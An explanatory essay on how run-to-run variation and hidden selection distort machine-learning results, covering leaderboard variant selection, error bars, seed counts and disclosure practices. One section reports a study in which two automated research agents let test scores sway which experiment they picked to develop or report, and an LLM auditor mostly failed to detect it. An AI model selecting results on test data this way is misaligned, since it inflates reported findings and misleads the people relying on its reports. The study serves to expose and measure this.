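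LMArena also objected that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores did not really differ. That is true, but Singh and colleagues knew that the copies were equally good. Their complaint was that a provider could publish the higher score anyway. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so two copies should differ by about 12 points on average and the best of 50 would gain about 24. LMArena's estimate of an 11-point gain from 50 copies implies a standard deviation of about 5. Much of this disagreement therefore depends on how many votes each variant receives before the provider chooses one.

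*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator, argues that variants with different training may truly differ in quality, and that helping a provider find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. Only the part of a variant's lead that comes from noise in a limited number of votes is false. Between identical copies, the whole lead is noise, as it is between repeated evaluation runs of one model. The experiments by Jordan and by Dufour and colleagues showed that training runs with different seeds fall between these two cases.

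Fresh votes remove the false part of the lead, but only if the published score excludes the old votes. Readers still can't tell from the fresh votes how many variants the company tried, or whether the winner is better at anything except pleasing the Arena's voters. In April 2025 the Arena acknowledged a related problem with Llama 4, saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the model it had entered was customized for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

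Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted to the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results," according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This is direct testimony of selective reporting at a major company, but it concerns a choice among models and does not show how common it is to hide runs of a single model.

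### When software chooses the experiment

AI systems can now carry out a machine learning project from the first idea to the written paper. They can run many experiments quickly and automatically select which one to develop or report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether test scores influenced that selection in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

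They had each system carry out 20 projects on an invented task, classifying strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule. From the logs of each project, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, and gave them to the part of the system that picks the most promising candidate. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and asked the system to pick again. They repeated each choice ten times, for 200 choices per system in each condition. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same way in both conditions.

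| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

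Both systems changed their choices, and the change was large for The AI Scientist v2. It never chose the lowest-ranked candidate with the original scores, but chose it about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. The 200 choices are not fully independent, because they come from 20 projects repeated ten times, but such a large shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

The reversed scores are artificial, and a careful human might also distrust an experiment that did well in validation and badly on the test. But neither system kept test scores away from the component that chose among the candidates. The study does not measure how much this selection inflates reported scores. Each candidate was a whole experiment with its own plan and code, so the candidates differed in method as well as luck.

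Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect this kind of selection in 200 projects, half of them biased. Given only the finished paper, the model flagged 32% of the biased projects and 25% of the clean ones, which is little better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it flagged 67% of the biased projects, but still flagged 27% of the clean ones.

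## How should results that vary between runs be reported?

Suppose a team trains a new method five times and gets scores of 71.2, 72.0, 72.4, 73.1 and 75.3. The baseline scores 73.5. If the team reports only its best run, the new method appears to beat the baseline by 1.8 points. But the five runs average 72.8, and four of them scored below the baseline.

The *standard deviation* measures how far individual runs fall from their average. The squared differences from 72.8 add up to 9.70. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives 1.56. More runs make this estimate more reliable, but they don't make it systematically smaller.

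The *standard error* measures how much the average would vary if the team repeated the whole experiment. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or 1.56/√5 = 0.70. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

A *95% confidence interval* comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. For five runs, it extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, here from 70.9 to 74.7. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs estimate the spread only roughly. The baseline's 73.5 lies inside the interval, so the five runs don't show whether the new method is better or worse. If the 73.5 comes from a single run, it is uncertain too.

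The team could truthfully report 72.8 ± 1.6, 72.8 ± 0.7 or 72.8 ± 1.9, depending on which of the three quantities it chose. A ± sign means little unless the paper states which quantity follows it, how many runs there were and what changed between them.

### What should change between runs?

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each source of randomness affected results on five tasks: classifying photographs, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one text follows from another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only that source's seed.

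The largest source of variation was the choice of data, measured by redrawing the training examples at random and testing each model on the examples left out. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance (the square of the standard deviation). Changing the order of the training examples or repeating the automatic hyperparameter search had an effect of similar size to changing the weights. The total variation was about as large as typical published improvements.

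Most of the data effect comes from the limited size of the test set. If a model is right with probability *p* on each of *n* independent test examples, its score has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This formula closely matched the variation Bouthillier and colleagues observed. For a model that is right 72.8% of the time, the standard deviation across test sets of 1,000 examples would be about 1.4 points, even without retraining.

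Many papers vary only the initial weights, and this improves the average surprisingly little. Runs that share a data split and hyperparameters also share whatever luck came with them, and averaging can't remove shared luck. If one score has variance *V* and the scores have an average correlation of ρ, the average of *k* runs has variance

*V*/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) · ρ · *V*

With ρ = 0.5, ten runs reduce the variance to 0.55*V* and a hundred runs reduce it to 0.505*V*. It never falls below 0.5*V*, which is roughly the variance of two independent runs. In the experiments, 100 runs that varied only the weights were at best about as precise as two fully independent repetitions. Runs that varied the data instead were as precise as 2 to 10 repetitions, and runs that varied everything except the hyperparameters were as precise as 2 to 100, depending on the task.

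A fully independent repetition includes a new hyperparameter search, and 100 of those took 1,070 hours. Searching once and then training 100 times took 21 hours. Randomizing the other sources of variation adds no time, because the 100 runs take equally long whichever sources vary. These results support Bethard's complaint that seed-only comparisons sample too narrowly, and they suggest that searching once and randomizing the other sources is a partial remedy.

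### Deciding whether one method is better

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that method A beats method B when each runs once. Researchers train the methods in pairs, giving both the same data split and seeds where possible, and count how often A scores higher. Pairing removes some of the shared noise, so researchers can detect smaller differences with the same number of runs.

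They then compute a confidence interval for this probability and declare A better if the interval's lower end exceeds 0.5, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and its upper end exceeds 0.75, the smallest advantage they consider meaningful. If both methods have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations between their averages.

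The second condition excludes advantages that are clearly too small, but it doesn't establish that an advantage is large. For example, a method that wins 20 of 29 pairs has an estimated probability of winning of 0.69, with an interval of about 0.52 to 0.86. It passes even though the estimate is below 0.75.

To compare decision rules, they simulated scores using the spreads measured in the five tasks.

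| Rule | Runs per method | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare single runs | 1 | About 10% | About 75% |
| Compare averages against a fixed threshold | 50 | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability that A beats B | 50 | About 5% | About 30% |

The averages did badly because the threshold required a method to win by about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. A method could therefore fail even when 50 runs had measured a smaller advantage precisely. A t-test avoids this because the difference it requires shrinks as runs are added. The advantage over single runs also comes partly from having 50 times as many runs, so the table does not show how well the recommended rule works with three or five.

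### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that each method needs 29 runs to detect a 0.75 probability that one method beats the other, with 5% false positives and 5% misses. By the same formula, accepting 20% misses reduces the number to 17, while detecting a probability of 0.55 with the original error rates takes more than 700.

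Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, examined how many runs reinforcement learning experiments need. They compared two groups of five runs on a simulated running robot and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both groups used the same algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient).

Unlike Islam and colleagues, Colas and colleagues also estimated how often such a false difference occurs, by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG. With five runs per group, they found a false difference slightly more than 5% of the time using Welch's t-test, which allows the methods' scores to have different spreads. They found one about 10% of the time using a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores instead of assuming a bell curve. They recommend Welch's test and advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

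A test with few runs is more likely to miss a real improvement. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to the robot's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. In a pilot with five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that a test with five runs each would miss a real difference of this size 51% of the time, and a test with ten runs each would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs each, the averages differed by 1,633, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

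This calculation depends on the pilot's estimates of the gap and the spread. If the true gap were half as large, the team would need about four times as many runs. Small pilots also tend to underestimate the spread. In one example, a plausible error from a five-run pilot led to a plan for 7 runs when the comparison needed 17. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, which is more than many teams can do for the whole study. A team should fix the number of runs before looking at the results, because adding runs until a difference becomes significant is another form of selection.

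With few runs, a single extreme score can dominate the mean. Researchers in reinforcement learning often report the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In the opening example it is about 72.5, and the lucky 75.3 doesn't affect it. But it also drops failed runs. If a method fails in one run out of five, users need to know that, so a paper should print the individual scores as well.

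### Reporting the best run openly

A team that plans to train several models and deploy the best has good reason to report more than the average result. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) proposes reporting the expected best result of *n* runs, called Boo. Because *n* is the same for every method, a team can't improve its score simply by training more models.

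For normally distributed scores, the formula given earlier for the best of *k* runs applies. A team can also calculate the expected best score directly from the *m* runs it has. If it draws *n* scores at random, with replacement, the *i*-th lowest score is the highest drawn with probability (*i*/*m*)^*n* − ((*i* − 1)/*m*)^*n*. The average of the five scores in the opening example, weighted by these probabilities, gives an expected best of 73.5 for two runs and 74.0 for three. The new method matches the baseline's 73.5 with two attempts, but a fair comparison would give the baseline two attempts too.

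These figures assume the team picks the best run by the same score it reports. If it picks on validation data and reports the test score, the expected gain shrinks to ρ · *c*(*n*) · *s*, where ρ is now the correlation between validation and test scores. With a correlation of 0.4, choosing the best of ten runs raises the expected test score by 0.62 standard deviations instead of 1.54.

Bajgar and colleagues also object that an ordinary best score is almost impossible to refute. It means only that one model once reached that result, which is compatible with any number of worse replications. An expected best of *n* is a prediction about new runs that other teams can check, provided the original team included all its runs in the estimate.

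### Preventing hidden selection

Confidence intervals, significance tests, interquartile means and Boo all assume that the runs in the calculation are representative. A team can still train ten models, discard seven and apply any of these methods to the rest. In the simulation described earlier, runs selected this way passed a t-test too often.

Reporting more results doesn't necessarily help. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) studied researchers who choose which datasets to report. They treated each result as an independent draw, so their mathematics also applies to runs. If a new method is no better than the baseline and a team has 20 results to choose from, the chance that at least one passes a test with a 5% false positive rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

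A team that reports the best ten of the 20 is even more likely to succeed. Those ten differences average about 0.77 standard deviations above zero, and a one-sided test with a known standard deviation requires an average of only 1.645/√10, or 0.52. With the best 100 of 200, the average stays near 0.8 while the required average falls to 0.16. Komiyama and Maehara prove that a team can almost always obtain a false "significant" improvement this way if it reports a large number of results that make up less than half of the total.

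A stricter test could correct for the selection, but only if readers knew how many results the team had to choose from. It would also reject smaller improvements from honest teams. Komiyama and Maehara prefer to have an inspector collect fresh results and check whether their average matches the published one. Using 66 datasets, they showed that selective reporting could make logistic regression appear to outperform a generally stronger method, and that an inspector could detect the bias. The equivalent for runs is to train again with new seeds, which works best when the code is public and training takes little compute.

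Bajgar and colleagues searched the 194 papers from ICLR 2017, a major deep learning conference, and found common terms for hypothesis testing in only 11 and the phrase "confidence interval" also in 11. A paper could still have reported a standard deviation without using any of these terms. Conference rules have mostly addressed error bars. NeurIPS, another major conference, now has authors fill in a checklist with a question about error bars, but an author could answer it truthfully after discarding seven of ten runs.

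Three further disclosures address selection directly:

- **Seeds declared in advance.** A team that commits to seeds 1 to 10 before training can't quietly leave out seed 4. The commitment needs a public date. In their study of explanations, Hinns and colleagues showed that someone who has already picked a favorable item can often find a reasonable-sounding rule that ranks it first.
- **A count of all runs.** This should include failed runs and those used for tuning, since small changes to the code act like new seeds.
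- **Released logs.** Outsiders can compare them with the declared seeds and the count.

A dishonest team can still get around these measures by deleting logs or declaring its seeds after a private trial, but it then has to make a false statement instead of just leaving something out. Hinns and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about explanations. Even with full access to the procedure, auditors often couldn't distinguish cherry-picked explanations from honest ones, so the paper recommends fixed procedures and reproducibility over detection after the fact.

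### When a model can be trained only once

Training a large model can be too expensive to repeat ten times, so a paper can reasonably report a score that isn't averaged over training runs. The paper should still report the score's uncertainty, because two of the three main kinds can be measured without retraining.

| Uncertainty | How to measure it | Possible with one trained model? |
|---|---|---|
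| Training spread | Train again with new seeds | No |
| Evaluation spread | Test the same model again | Yes |
| Item sampling error | Resample the test questions | Yes |

The kind of variation that matters most depends on the system. Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models that interpret images and video from fixed cameras in *VANTAGE-Bench*. They estimated how much scores depended on the choice of test items by resampling the items 10,000 times and recalculating each score. The typical 95% interval was ±1.00 points for a task with 3,276 items and ±7.47 for one with 163, so a two-point lead could be meaningful on the first task but not on the second.

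They also tested one model three times with different seeds, and on five tasks its scores had standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.42 points. On the task with 163 items, the standard error from item sampling was about 12 times the standard deviation across seeds. Evaluation spread was small because the models used greedy decoding. They retrained no models, so the experiment does not measure training spread. When a model samples its answers, evaluation spread can be much larger, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs on small tests.

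In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek, using different data and training recipes. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had tested, while item sampling error was only ±3.4. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

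With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that each version would need about 11 seeds to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either. These seed counts are very uncertain because the standard deviation was estimated from only three runs, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those limits, the same formula gives between 3 and about 400 seeds for the larger effect.

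Kirouane and Petrocheilos nevertheless found one accuracy effect that they could support without repeating any recipe dozens of times. They compared 15 models trained with various recipes, and the models given a second phase of training on ordinary instructions differed in accuracy from the rest by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008). Some other results barely changed with the seed. All three retrained models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words. A few runs can therefore be enough to show a large, stable change in behavior, even when they are far too few to show a small change in accuracy.

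Researchers may also need fewer runs if they extract more information from each one. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three kinds of image classifier on three datasets, 50 times each. If runs with a low validation error early in training also tend to finish with high scores, part of the final variation is predictable, and subtracting that part can narrow the confidence interval without changing the reported average. Huang adjusted each model's scores using only that model's logs, because a shared adjustment could remove part of the real difference between models.

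With 50 runs per model, this adjustment narrowed the interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%, with the largest reduction equivalent to adding about ten runs. With ten runs per model, the interval widened in all nine because ten runs were too few to estimate the adjustment reliably, so the method offers little to a team that can do only a few runs. Searching the logs for the statistic that best predicted the final score also backfired in six of nine cases, so Huang advises choosing the statistic in advance.

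A team that can train its full-size model only once can retrain smaller versions to estimate roughly how much scores vary between training runs, though the variation may differ at full size. Without that estimate, the team's scores support a claim about that model but not about the training method.
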